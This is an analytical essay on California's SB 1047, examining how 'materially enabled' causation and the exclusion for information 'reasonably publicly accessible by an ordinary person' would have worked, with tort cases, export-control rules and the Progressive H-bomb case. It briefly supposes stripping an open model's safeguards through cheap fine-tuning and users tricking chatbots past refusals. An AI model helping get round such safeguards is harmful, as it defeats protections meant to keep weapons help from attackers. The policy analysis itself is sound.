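News coverage linked the August amendments closely to Anthropic. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. The company wanted the state to focus on punishing developers after a catastrophe and to leave them mostly free to decide how to prevent one. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it. If a catastrophe occurred and flaws in the protocol "materially contributed" to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

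Anthropic contrasted a model with a laptop to explain why a developer should answer for other people's crimes. If a terrorist planned an attack on a laptop, it argued, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse. This was a reply to the library argument, though Anthropic did not apply it to public information. By its reasoning, a developer might owe some care even over facts that a library also holds, because a model, unlike a book, can decline to repeat them.

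Wiener adopted much of what Anthropic wanted. He removed the Frontier Model Division, a uniform pricing requirement, and the threat of perjury charges, and he made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* credits Anthropic with requesting the limit on enforcement before harm occurs. It overstates that change, because the Attorney General could still seek an injunction against a dangerous release. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as about halfway between its own version and the original.

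Anthropic had requested only two changes to the definition of critical harm. It wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations that served the national security objectives of the United States, and to delete the "vague catch-all" category of other grave harms. Neither change is in the final text.

Anthropic did not mention public information in its July letter, so the letter cannot be the source of the "ordinary person" wording. Calvin credited the August amendments in general to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" but did not say who had asked for this one. An AI company probably did not, since the change made more harms count against developers. The wording more likely came from the work that Wiener had promised the privacy committee in June.

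## What it means for a model to "materially enable" a harm

The words "ordinary person" apply only to whether someone could have got the information elsewhere. The bill separately required that a covered model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A model can make a great difference to an attack by providing information available in any library, and it can reveal a secret without making any difference if the attacker did not need it.

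"Caused" fits a model that does the damage itself, such as by breaking into a power grid's controls. "Materially enabled" fits a model that helps a person who then does the damage, which is how most people imagine an AI-assisted biological attack. The bill defined neither phrase. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June 2024 version still called for proposed jury instructions to be submitted to the Judicial Council, which publishes California's standard instructions. The final text has no such provision, so a court would have had to work out the meaning from general tort law and what the bill's supporters had written.

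### But-for cause and substantial factor

The simplest legal test of causation is the "but for" test, under which conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A landlord's failure to fix a door lock is a but-for cause of a burglary if the burglar came through that door and would otherwise have gone home, but not if he would have climbed through a window instead.

California juries apply a slightly different test, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means that reasonable people would see it as having played a part. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. This test includes the but-for test, because conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred anyway. The California Supreme Court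 observed in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, that the two tests generally produce the same results.

The but-for and substantial-factor tests give different results when two independent forces both act and either would have been enough to cause the harm. If two arsonists light separate fires that merge and destroy a house, neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. California law can still hold both arsonists responsible. By the same reasoning, if an attacker got complete instructions from two covered models and used both, neither developer could avoid responsibility by arguing that the other's model would have been enough.

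"Substantial" also requires less than it might seem to. In Rutherford, the court warned against overemphasizing the word, because defendants whose conduct was plainly a but-for cause had been arguing that their part was too small to count. In a later case, Bockrath, the court wrote that even "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". If "materially enabled" meant the same thing, a single sentence from a model could be enough, provided the attack would have failed without it.

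However, the drafters did not use California's standard term, and in August they changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". A developer could have argued that the new word ruled out small contributions, even decisive ones. That would be a strange result for a weapon, because the last missing step may take one line to explain. A court would more sensibly have measured the help by its effect than by its length.

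The bill's definition compares the world with the model to the world without it, whereas the comparison in an ordinary negligence case removes only the defendant's careless act. A model can therefore materially enable a critical harm even if its developer did nothing wrong, as when an attacker gets past sensible safeguards with a trick that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Meeting the definition brought a harm within the developer's duties, but the developer was liable only if it had also breached one of them.

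### A criminal between the developer and the harm

In a weapons case, someone other than the developer does the killing, and the developer's natural defence is that this person's crime was a superseding cause, an act that breaks the chain of causation. Courts once treated later crimes as superseding causes almost automatically, but in 1979 a California appeal court wrote in Kane v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity that the old rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity".

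The defence now depends mainly on foreseeability. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant avoids liability if it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit that type of crime. California has also made the defence much harder to use by adopting the principle that a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability when the likelihood of that crime is the hazard that makes the defendant's conduct careless.

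That principle fits SB 1047 closely. Developers would have had to test whether their models could help with biological weapons because someone might use that help. A company that had run such tests could hardly have called a biological attack unforeseeable. Showing that the attacker chose an unexpected pathogen would not have helped the company much either, since the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) quotes a ruling that only "the general character of the event or harm" has to be foreseeable.

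The developer could still have disputed proximate cause. Other California decisions describe crime as ordinarily superseding earlier negligence, and a company might say that one murderer among hundreds of millions of users was not "likely". The answer would probably be that with so many users, at least one is likely to attempt murder. Abungu (2026), in an article on foreseeability in tort law, argues that courts should keep examining the facts of each case when they decide proximate cause, so that liability does not extend too far.

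The phrase "materially enabled" implies that someone else acts, which answers much of the defence that a later crime breaks the chain of causation. If every later crime did so, the phrase would have almost no use in the weapons category. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, addressed the matter expressly. It counted a harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York later dropped both conditions, according to the Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

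### How supporters read the phrase

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly read "materially enabled" as a but-for test, sometimes a demanding one. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, predicted that judges would often consider whether "the malicious actor [could] have just caused the harm anyway". It was discussing the exclusion for harms that the developer's own conduct did not enable, but the main definition uses the same words, so the reading ought to apply there too.

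thezvi wrote that to materially enable a harm meant to make a significant contribution, one that was "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". In that account the word "materially" only made explicit what courts would probably have done anyway.

Another supporter signed a letter in favour of the bill after reading it in full and discussing the tort terms with a law professor. This supporter applied a stricter test, under which the disaster must not have been possible without the model. If a model halved a terrorist's costs by giving more useful information than the internet, that probably would not count, because a determined terrorist would still go ahead at twice the price. A hundredfold cut in costs and advice that no human expert was willing to give would probably both count.

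### Half the cost and a hundredth of the cost

To illustrate these multiples with invented numbers, suppose a weapon costs $1 million to make without a covered model, and ten groups want one. Their budgets are $5,000, $8,000, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $90,000, $150,000, $300,000, $600,000 and $2 million.

| Effect of the model | Cost of the weapon | Groups that can afford it | Groups that could not afford it before |
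|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Halves the cost | $500,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cuts the cost a hundredfold | $10,000 | 8 | 7 |

The hundredfold cut clearly matters far more. But the halving is a but-for cause for the group with $600,000, which can build the weapon only because the model halved the cost. Even the hundredfold cut is not a but-for cause for the group with $2 million, because it could have paid the full price. After a real attack, the question would be whether the attacker could afford the weapon at the reduced price but not at the full price, and the size of the discount would only be a clue.

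Before release, the developer has no particular attacker to consider, so it has to estimate the risk across all potential attackers. If each group that can afford the weapon has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent without the model, about 2 percent if the model halves the cost, and nearly 8 percent if it cuts the cost a hundredfold. Halving the cost doubles the risk in this example but might change nothing if the groups had different budgets, so a developer could not safely have assumed that a halving never matters.

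A model might also change a group's chance of success. Suppose it raises that chance from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, and never causes a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Exactly half of the successes would then have depended on the model. A civil court needs causation to be more likely than not, so with no other evidence it would fall just short of finding that the model caused a given success. If the model instead raised the chance from 4 in 10,000 to 4 in 100, 99 percent of the successes would have depended on it. This arithmetic gives some support to the view that a factor of two is not enough and a factor of a hundred is, though for a different reason from the one about determined terrorists.

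Expert advice is harder to assess by cost. If every competent scientist would refuse to help an attacker, even a rich group could not buy their advice, and a model that provides it may be decisive. If a competent scientist would do the work for a fee the group could afford, the model has only saved the group that fee.

### When public information makes the difference

Causation and public access are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Each example in the table assumes that an attack with mass casualties followed.

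| Materially enabled? | Publicly accessible? | Example | Critical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model solves a production problem that had defeated the attacker, and no one has published the solution | Yes |
| No | No | The model reveals an unpublished shortcut that saves the attacker one afternoon | No, because the causal test fails |
| No | Yes | The model repeats a passage from a textbook that the attacker already owns and understands | No, for both reasons |
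| Yes | Yes | The model gives the attacker a fact that is in ordinary textbooks, and he would have given up without it | No, because of the exclusion |

The last row is the contested one. An ordinary person could have found the fact, but this attacker would not have, perhaps because he was impatient or did not know what to look for. Nobody would have died if he had not asked the model, yet the developer would not have had to guard against this harm.

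The exclusion applies even when information from a model materially enabled the harm, because it expressly removes harms "caused or materially enabled" by information that an ordinary person could have learned elsewhere. Under the spring test, by contrast, a harm would have counted if the model made it sufficiently easier to cause, wherever the information came from.

People who accept the library argument will think the exclusion is right, because a librarian who hands over a textbook may also be a but-for cause of what the reader does with it, and nobody suggests that librarians should assess the risk first. Those who worry about ease of use will think it is wrong, because it excludes cases in which someone would never have attempted an attack without a patient tutor. However, the exclusion covers only publicly accessible information, and some of a tutor's help, such as diagnosing a failed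 experiment, may produce information that no public source contains.

Most real conversations would mix public and new material. Suppose a model gives an attacker fifty textbook facts and one unpublished correction, all of which he needs. Read very literally, the exclusion might apply because publicly accessible information materially enabled the harm. But so did the unpublished correction, and applying the exclusion would exempt a dangerous secret just because it came with common knowledge. The sensible approach is to set the public facts aside and consider whether the rest materially enabled the harm.

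### Whether the exclusion is redundant

The exclusion for publicly accessible information can be read as only restating the causal test. On this reading, if the attacker could have found the information with a web search, they could have carried out the attack without the model, so the model did not materially enable it. The section-by-section summary gives this reading some support, since it describes the exclusion as limiting the bill to "marginal risks". The bill also contained at least one provision meant only as a clarification. Calvin explained the separate exclusion for harms the developer did not enable as a statement that ordinary tort law still applied.

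Whether this view is right depends on whether the causal test concerns what the attacker could have done without the model or what the attacker would have done. If a model enables a harm only when the attacker *could not* have caused it otherwise, accessible information will rarely pass the test, and the exclusion will add little. In tort law, however, causation depends on what *would* have happened. If a burglar could have climbed through the window but would have gone home if the lock had worked, the broken lock still caused the burglary. The summary's question conflates the two by contrasting an attacker who could have caused the harm anyway with one who would not have done so.

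On the "would" reading the two provisions are clearly different, and courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every provision an effect. The exclusion also refers to an ordinary person, while the causal test concerns the actual attacker. If a team of virologists would have found and understood an obscure paper by themselves, a model that summarised it made no difference, so the harm is not a critical harm even though the exclusion does not apply. Calvin's example of expert synthesis of obscure virology papers therefore makes sense only if the model did all or an important share of the expert's work.

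The exclusion is most plausibly redundant in clear cases, such as when a model repeats the first page of search results to someone who was already searching. Even then, it would have spared the developer from arguing about what the attacker would have done without the model.

### The two companion exclusions

SB 1047 counted a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative, so if a company built a model into a larger program, the model's developer might have been blamed for any disaster involving that program. The exclusion for combined software removes such harms from the definition of critical harm if the model did not materially add to the other software's ability to cause them. For example, a laboratory might use a covered model to write emails inside the program that runs its robots. If an intruder used the robots to make a toxin, the exclusion would apply because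 the model contributed nothing to the harm. It would not apply if the model had planned the robots' work.

The exclusion is oddly drafted because it depends on what the model contributed to the *other software*, not on what it contributed directly to the harm. Suppose a program packages a covered model with a biological design tool. The tool designs a pathogen without the model's help, and the model separately explains how to grow it. Read literally, the exclusion applies because the model did not improve the design tool, even though the model's advice may have been essential. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, closes the gap. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it excludes harm from combined software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

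The remaining exclusion covers harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable, which shifts the test from the model to the developer's conduct. The text does not require that the harm also result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care, although thezvi read the change that way. A careful developer can still enable a harm by creating or releasing a model, and the developer's care matters only under the duties elsewhere in the bill.

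This exclusion is narrower than it first appears, because if a covered model materially enabled a harm, creating the model almost always did too. The clearest exception is Calvin's case of a harmless model that a stranger makes dangerous. If the stranger could as easily have started from something else, the altered copy enabled the harm but the original developer did not.

The bill does not specify what "something else" may include. The public-information exclusion does not count other covered models as sources, but the causal test has no such limit. A developer that did not qualify for the exclusion might therefore have argued that its model did not materially enable the harm, because the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. The rule about merging fires would not clearly defeat this argument, since the attacker never used the rival's model and so it was not a force in the attack.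 A court would probably still have rejected the argument, because accepting it would have made the exclusion's limit on sources nearly pointless.

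## What counts as information an ordinary person can reasonably access

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excludes harm that a model's output materially enabled if the information was already public. In the final text, the exclusion applies to "information that a covered model or covered model derivative outputs" if it is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or derivative. The bill defines covered models and derivatives in detail, but it does not define "information", "accessible" or "ordinary person", and most of the difficult cases depend on those words.

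### Information and outputs

The bill defines artificial intelligence as a system that generates "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", so an output can be a command to a machine or a paragraph of text. But the exclusion covers only harm from the information in an output. The cyberattack category similarly distinguishes a model "conducting" an attack from one "providing precise instructions" for it.

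Whether the exclusion covers harm from computer code may depend on who runs the code. If a model outputs a well-known attack program and a user runs it, the developer can argue that the user could have downloaded the same program elsewhere. That argument is much weaker if the model runs the program itself.

"Information" has to mean the content of an answer rather than its exact words, because a chatbot words almost every answer differently and the exclusion would otherwise cover almost nothing. But content can be described at different levels of detail. Suppose a model gives directions from a particular hotel to a particular museum. Every street is on a public map, though perhaps nobody has ever written down that route. The streets are public information, but whether the route is too depends on how far the law counts what an ordinary person could work out from the map.

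People who discussed the bill online disagreed about whether a combination of public sources is itself publicly accessible. One argued that a model which combines existing sources to explain how to build a bomb has not invented any information, and that the legislature probably chose the word "accessible" to leave room for such synthesis. Nathan Calvin's explanation of the August amendments suggests otherwise. In his example, the virology papers were all public, but the harm still counted because combining them took experts. The two views are compatible if a combination counts as public when an ordinary person could make it, as with a route worked out from a map, but not when it requires an expert.

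The word "otherwise" prevents a developer from treating its own model's answer as the public source. The rule is less clear when a user posts that answer on a forum. The forum counts as a source if the word means where people find information, but not if it means where the information originated. The Assembly's privacy committee had complained about this loophole in June, which is a good reason to adopt the second reading. But that reading becomes hard to apply over time. After five years, a fact that began as a model's answer might have been independently checked and published in a dozen textbooks, and a court would be unlikely to call it secret.

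### Reasonably and publicly

"Publicly" refers to who may have the information, and "reasonably" most naturally refers to how much trouble or expense it takes to get it. A book that any library will lend easily meets both conditions. A document whose only copy is in a distant archive is open to the public, but few people would make the trip. A stolen document on a criminal forum is available to anyone who knows where to look, but an ordinary person would not know and might break the law by downloading it.

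The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable" as its example of what the bill left out. This is a clear case, but it doesn't define what is reasonably accessible, since a library book might qualify even if its contents can't be found through a search engine.

### Three readings of "ordinary person"

The phrase "by an ordinary person" can be read in at least three ways:

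- **The access reading.** An ordinary person can get hold of the document, whether or not they would understand it.
- **The comprehension reading.** An ordinary person can find the document, see that it is relevant and understand it.
- **The assisted reading.** An ordinary person can find and understand the information with the help of an AI model that the bill does not cover.

The access reading fits the dictionary meaning of the word, because people can have access to things they do not understand. But it makes the phrase nearly redundant, since the June wording already required information to be "publicly accessible", and anything the public can get, an ordinary person can get. Calvin also said that access limited to people with highly specialised skills would not be enough, which suggests that he was thinking about ability as well as permission.

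The comprehension reading gives the phrase a purpose but can make the exclusion very small. A supporter had assured readers that public information did not count. One critic replied that the ordinary person of tort law knows, for example, that ice makes roads slippery, but would not understand much of what programmers consider basic. On the critic's reading, a developer could be responsible for a harm even if all the information its model provided had been published.

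Another participant replied that the bill refers to what an ordinary person can access, not what they know. Few people know the height of the tallest mountain in Bolivia, but anyone can look it up. This answers the point about general knowledge but not the point about difficulty. An ordinary person could, in principle, study biology for six years and then read any virology paper. If the test allowed unlimited study, everything in print would be accessible to everyone. Only the word "reasonably" sets a limit, which seems to allow an afternoon with a dictionary but not a university degree.

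The assisted reading follows from the bill's limit on sources, which excludes covered models and their derivatives but not other AI. A cheap chatbot therefore counts as a source just as an encyclopedia does. This reading is also realistic, because many people now look things up by asking a chatbot. The same participant concluded that smaller models already made nearly all existing information available to ordinary people, so a covered model would have to do new intellectual work for its help to count toward critical harm.

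The assisted reading fits the text best, but under it the harm Calvin described could stop counting as critical harm without any change to the bill. That would happen once a chatbot the bill doesn't cover could reliably synthesise the obscure virology papers for an ordinary user.

### The biology teacher on YouTube

The critic who raised the ordinary person of tort law also thought the bill treated AI unfairly compared with human teachers. The critic imagined a biologist with a gift for explanation who posts lessons on YouTube. Students everywhere praise him, and within a few years some of them start companies. One viewer uses the lessons to make a weapon and kills people, but nobody holds the teacher liable, because the law strongly protects free speech. If a model explained biology just as well, with the same good results and the same single murderer, its developer could be liable under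 a law like SB 1047. The critic compared this to society tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

The comparison overlooks that a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the bill's main rules merely because someone misused its model. It also overlooks that the teacher's videos are a public source. If the model explains a topic no better than the videos do, an ordinary person could have learned the same thing from them, and the exclusion applies. The exclusion therefore covers more as more good teachers post online. The unequal treatment remains only for explanations that are better than anything available to the public or that answer a question no video addresses.

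The participant who distinguished access from knowledge answered that a chatbot is like a private tutor, not a YouTuber, and that prosecutors would investigate a tutor who gave one pupil step-by-step help with designing a biological weapon and then planning its release, whatever good he had done for others. This is a fair description of how people use chatbots, but a model's developer, unlike the tutor, usually doesn't know what the user is planning.

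The same participant said that ordinary people do not frequently watch videos and then commit mass-casualty attacks, and was not sure that a layperson had ever carried one out without experts doing the hard parts. If laypeople began to do so with the help of models, something would have changed. The apparent rarity of such attacks is some evidence that public explanations are not enough on their own. It does not show that better explanations would be enough, because laypeople may also lack laboratory skill, or simply the wish to kill.

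Someone else drew the odd conclusion from the exchange that people should publish useful science clearly enough for any ordinary person to understand. The exclusion would have rewarded this. A developer worried about a dangerous topic could have put a plain-language guide to it on its own website, which is a source other than a covered model. SB 1047 would then not have applied to its model's answers on that topic. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied to the guide, and few companies would have wanted their name on it.

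### A human expert as the baseline

In a discussion of another guide to the bill, a reader feared that the bill would make it illegal to release a competent model whose safeguards people could remove. The reader proposed a more generous standard, which would permit any output that was public or that a human expert could have supplied. Models could then write computer viruses, since people already can, but could not design frightening new biological viruses from scratch or self-replicating nanotechnology, since human experts cannot. If this seemed too risky, the reader suggested applying the expert standard only to cyberattacks.

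SB 1047 would not have prohibited releasing a model just because it could write a good computer virus. It prohibited a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But "ordinary person" is a low baseline for software, because the average person cannot write a virus.

Another participant objected that a human who writes viruses charges far more than a model does. The reader agreed but said that models make useful work cheaper too. The objection is hard to answer for weapons, because part of what protects the public from biological weapons is that few people have the expertise and most of them would refuse to help. If 10,000 people could in theory carry out some dangerous step, an expert baseline would allow a model to teach it to 100 million users because the information was not new. Calvin's explanation rules out this result. The expert baseline is more plausible for software,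 because defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, and can distribute a repair much faster than a health service can distribute a vaccine.

### Smaller models as public sources

A model that stayed within either the computing threshold of 10^26 operations or the $100 million cost threshold was outside the bill, so it could count as a public source. One supporter's guide treated every model existing in August 2024 as outside the bill, with one or two possible exceptions. Developers of the next generation could therefore have used nearly all the chatbots then on the market as their baseline.

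The baseline would have risen as computing became cheaper. If a dollar buys *p* operations, the largest training run outside the bill is 10^26 or 10^8 × *p* operations, whichever is greater. The table assumes, for illustration, that *p* starts at 10^18 and doubles every two years, and that better training methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given ability. It leaves out the yearly adjustment for inflation.

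| Years from the start | Largest run outside the bill | The same ability with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 8 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^28 |

On these assumptions, after four years a company could train a model that the bill didn't cover but that matched one needing 64 times the original threshold. Any information this model would provide to an ordinary person would then count as publicly accessible under the exclusion. The Government Operations Agency could not have prevented this because it had no power to lower the dollar threshold.

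The exclusion did not count information available only from other covered models, but it did count information from the models of smaller developers, who had no duties under the bill. If one small company carelessly released a model that explained something dangerous, every large company would then be free to stop guarding against the same explanation. This is a problem, though someone who cares only about marginal risk may disagree, because an expensive model adds little by repeating an answer that a cheap one already gives.

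The bill's odd definition of a derivative would have made this worse. Read literally, it leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies. Someone could therefore have used cheap fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from an open covered model and published the result as a new source that was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer could then have argued that everything in the stripped copy was now public. A court would surely have resisted this argument, since the copy's knowledge came from the covered model.

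Two features of chatbots complicate the assisted reading. Many refuse dangerous requests, and information that a user can get only by tricking a chatbot is not obviously accessible to an ordinary person. Chatbots also make mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a small model gets each step right 90 percent of the time while a covered model gets each right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the small model gets all ten steps right about 35 percent of the time and the covered model about 90 percent. A beginner who cannot tell which step is wrong gets far more help from the covered model, even though nearly every individual fact was available from the small one. The bill gives no guidance on how reliable a source must be.

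### Seven test cases

The table applies each reading to seven kinds of help. "Excluded" means the harm would not be a critical harm, even if the model had materially enabled it.

| Help from the model | Access reading | Comprehension reading | Assisted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an easily found page | Excluded | Excluded if an ordinary reader can follow the page | Excluded |
| Reports a paywalled paper | Probably excluded | Not excluded if only specialists can follow the paper | Excluded if a smaller model can explain the paper |
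| Assembles scattered facts into a plan | Excluded if the facts are the "information", but not if the plan is | Not excluded if the assembly takes an expert | Excluded if a smaller model can assemble the same plan |
| Explains jargon | Excluded | Depends on how hard the ordinary explanations are | Usually excluded |
| Troubleshoots over many turns | Excluded only if a public source contains the diagnosis | Usually not excluded | Excluded if a smaller model can reach the same diagnosis |
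| Produces a new design | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded, if at all, only where a smaller model can produce the design |
| Acts as an agent | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

On the access reading, a court would probably call a $40 paywalled paper reasonably accessible, since most people could pay for it and some could borrow it free through a library. The case is weaker for a subscription that costs $30,000 a year and is sold only to companies. If price decides the issue, the model's contribution is to save the user money, which may or may not satisfy the separate causation test.

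The two readings differ most over jargon. Suppose a paper is free to download but uses forty technical terms, and a model rewrites it in plain English. On the access reading, nothing in the answer is new, because anyone could have looked up each term. On the comprehension reading, an ordinary person could not reasonably access the information until the model explained it. One participant in the online debate thought that such help could be a material contribution, unless the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert to explain the paper. That exception concerns causation, because the exclusion does not depend on whom the attacker could hire.

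Troubleshooting is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the user has just said. Suppose a beginner tells a chatbot that the third pin in a lock keeps springing back, and after several questions the chatbot concludes that the beginner is turning the lock too gently. A manual may include the general rule that too little turning force lets pins fall, but not the diagnosis that this is the beginner's problem. The help is public if "information" means the rule, but new if it means the diagnosis. The second interpretation seems better, since the beginner already had the manual and was stuck. But a smaller chatbot might well have asked the same questions, in which case the assisted reading excludes the harm anyway.

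New designs raise the question of whether information can be accessible before it exists. Participants in one discussion disagreed about this when considering fake pornographic images. One thought the exclusion plainly covered anything ordinary people could generate with widely used smaller models. The other replied that a fake image of a particular person is not information those models have already generated, even if they could generate it on request. Similarly, someone may never have written down the product of two long numbers, but anyone with a calculator can get it in seconds, so it would be strange to call it inaccessible. A design that a small model produces just as easily seems similar. The comparison is poor if the model produces the design once in ten thousand attempts and only an expert could pick it out.

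The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to the actions a model takes as an agent. Suppose a model orders supplies, books equipment and runs machines for someone who is making a weapon, and every step is in a public manual. The harm comes largely from the model's work, not from anything the user learned. The weapons category does not distinguish between instructing and acting, so this help can count towards a critical harm even though the manual is public. The exclusion would have protected developers less as people began using models to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions.

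### Public weapons information in older law

In 1979, the federal government asked a court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the article contained only material "readily available to any diligent seeker". The government replied that it could restrict even public facts if they became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

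In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He found ideas in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources. He added that, even if some of the information was public, the court had to recognise the "human skills and expertise" that had gone into the article. Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. As an example of how much a skilled person can learn from public material, Warren mentioned G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

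Warren thought that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some "blind alleys", though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. That reasoning is closer to the spring version of SB 1047, which was based on difficulty, than to the final exclusion, which is based on access. A diligent seeker is also more capable than an ordinary person. If Warren was right that an expert can create something new by selecting and joining public facts, a model that does the same work has also produced new information.

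In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. The government had declassified two reports by mistake, and they had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. Warren held that the mistake had not put them in "the public domain". He also discounted recent newspaper and magazine articles, because he saw a marked difference between setting out the key ideas precisely and "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important". The same distinction could apply to a small chatbot that gives the right answer among several wrong ones.

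SB 1047 contained no rule about information made public by official mistake. If the test is whether an ordinary person could obtain the information, the library reports would have counted as accessible for as long as they stayed on the shelf. If the person must also be able to understand it, the reports probably would not have counted, since few visitors would have known what they were looking at. In March, Warren had observed that not all the data was public "in the same fashion", a distinction that resembles the "substantially similar form" test in California's later SB 53.

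The ruling carries limited authority because it was a trial judge's preliminary decision about stopping a publication, and the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University. *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The episode also shows how quickly information can become publicly accessible. An exclusion like SB 1047's might not have applied to a harm from Morland's material in June, when Warren found that no public source contained a full account, but it might well have applied in November.

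US export controls come much closer to the access reading. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, but generally exempt unclassified technology that is already "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the federal regulation, technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This includes technology made available through libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions that any individual can buy. A paywalled paper is therefore published, whether or not an ordinary person could find or understand it. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it means that a paper only 50 people in the world understand is treated the same way as a newspaper.

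The regulation makes an exception for certain files with machine instructions for producing a firearm or its main components. These files remain controlled even after someone posts them online if they are "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer. The drafters evidently thought that a file a machine can use directly is more dangerous than a description a person must interpret, even if the file is public. SB 1047's exclusion had no such exception. If an ordinary person could download such a file, a model that reproduced it would have been within the exclusion, at least until the model started operating the machine.

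Federal criminal law, by contrast, does not exempt public information. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using them, if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A person who photocopies a library book on explosives for a friend commits the crime if he knows that the friend is planning a bombing, but a librarian who lent the book without knowing about the plan does not.

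Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The Senate approved a ban on such instruction that year, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study by the Attorney General. The study found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available, that criminals had used them and would do so again, and that existing law had gaps. Congress later passed the law partly because such information was easy to obtain, which SB 1047's drafters treated as a reason to exempt developers.

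Both choices make sense given each law's other requirements. Section 842(p) needs no exemption for public information, because the requirement of intent or knowledge already protects teachers, publishers and librarians. That requirement would also protect almost every AI developer, since a company rarely knows what a particular user is planning. Liability under SB 1047 required only a failure to take reasonable care, so the drafters needed another way to separate dangerous help from ordinary teaching, and they used the availability of the information.

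The Congressional Research Service also described a constitutional distinction that bears on the YouTube teacher. The Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision allows the government to punish people for advocating crime only when they intend to incite it and the crime is likely to follow imminently. Later decisions, the report said, have been thought to allow more flexibility when a speaker instructs particular individuals in committing a specific offence. A video for the general public is on the protected side of that distinction, unlike private coaching of a would-be killer. A chatbot talks to millions of people but instructs each of them individually. SB 1047's exclusion did not distinguish between public and individual instruction, because it depended on whether the information was public and not on how the model taught it.

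## How a developer or a court would have had to prove it

Under SB 1047, what was already public would have mattered at two points. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could materially enable a critical harm, and could have left out any harm that the exclusion covered. This would have required predicting what millions of users might learn from the model. After an attack, the Attorney General and the developer might have argued in court over what had been publicly accessible. The court would have had only one attacker to consider, and might have had a record of that person's conversation with the model.

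### Testing against a public baseline

The bill would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A test of the model alone is easy to repeat, because anyone with access can ask it the same questions, but a comparison with public sources is harder because the sources change. Someone who reran the search a year later would find new papers, dead links and new chatbots that the bill did not cover. A careful developer would have kept dated copies of everything its testers found.

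The developer owed reasonable care but did not have to run an experiment. The California Legislature's final text required it to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. The bill also required the Government Operations Agency to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, starting by January 1, 2027. The agency could have used this guidance to describe a baseline, for example by deciding how long a tester should search. But penalties could apply to violations from January 1, 2026, so developers might have had to guess at the baseline for a year.

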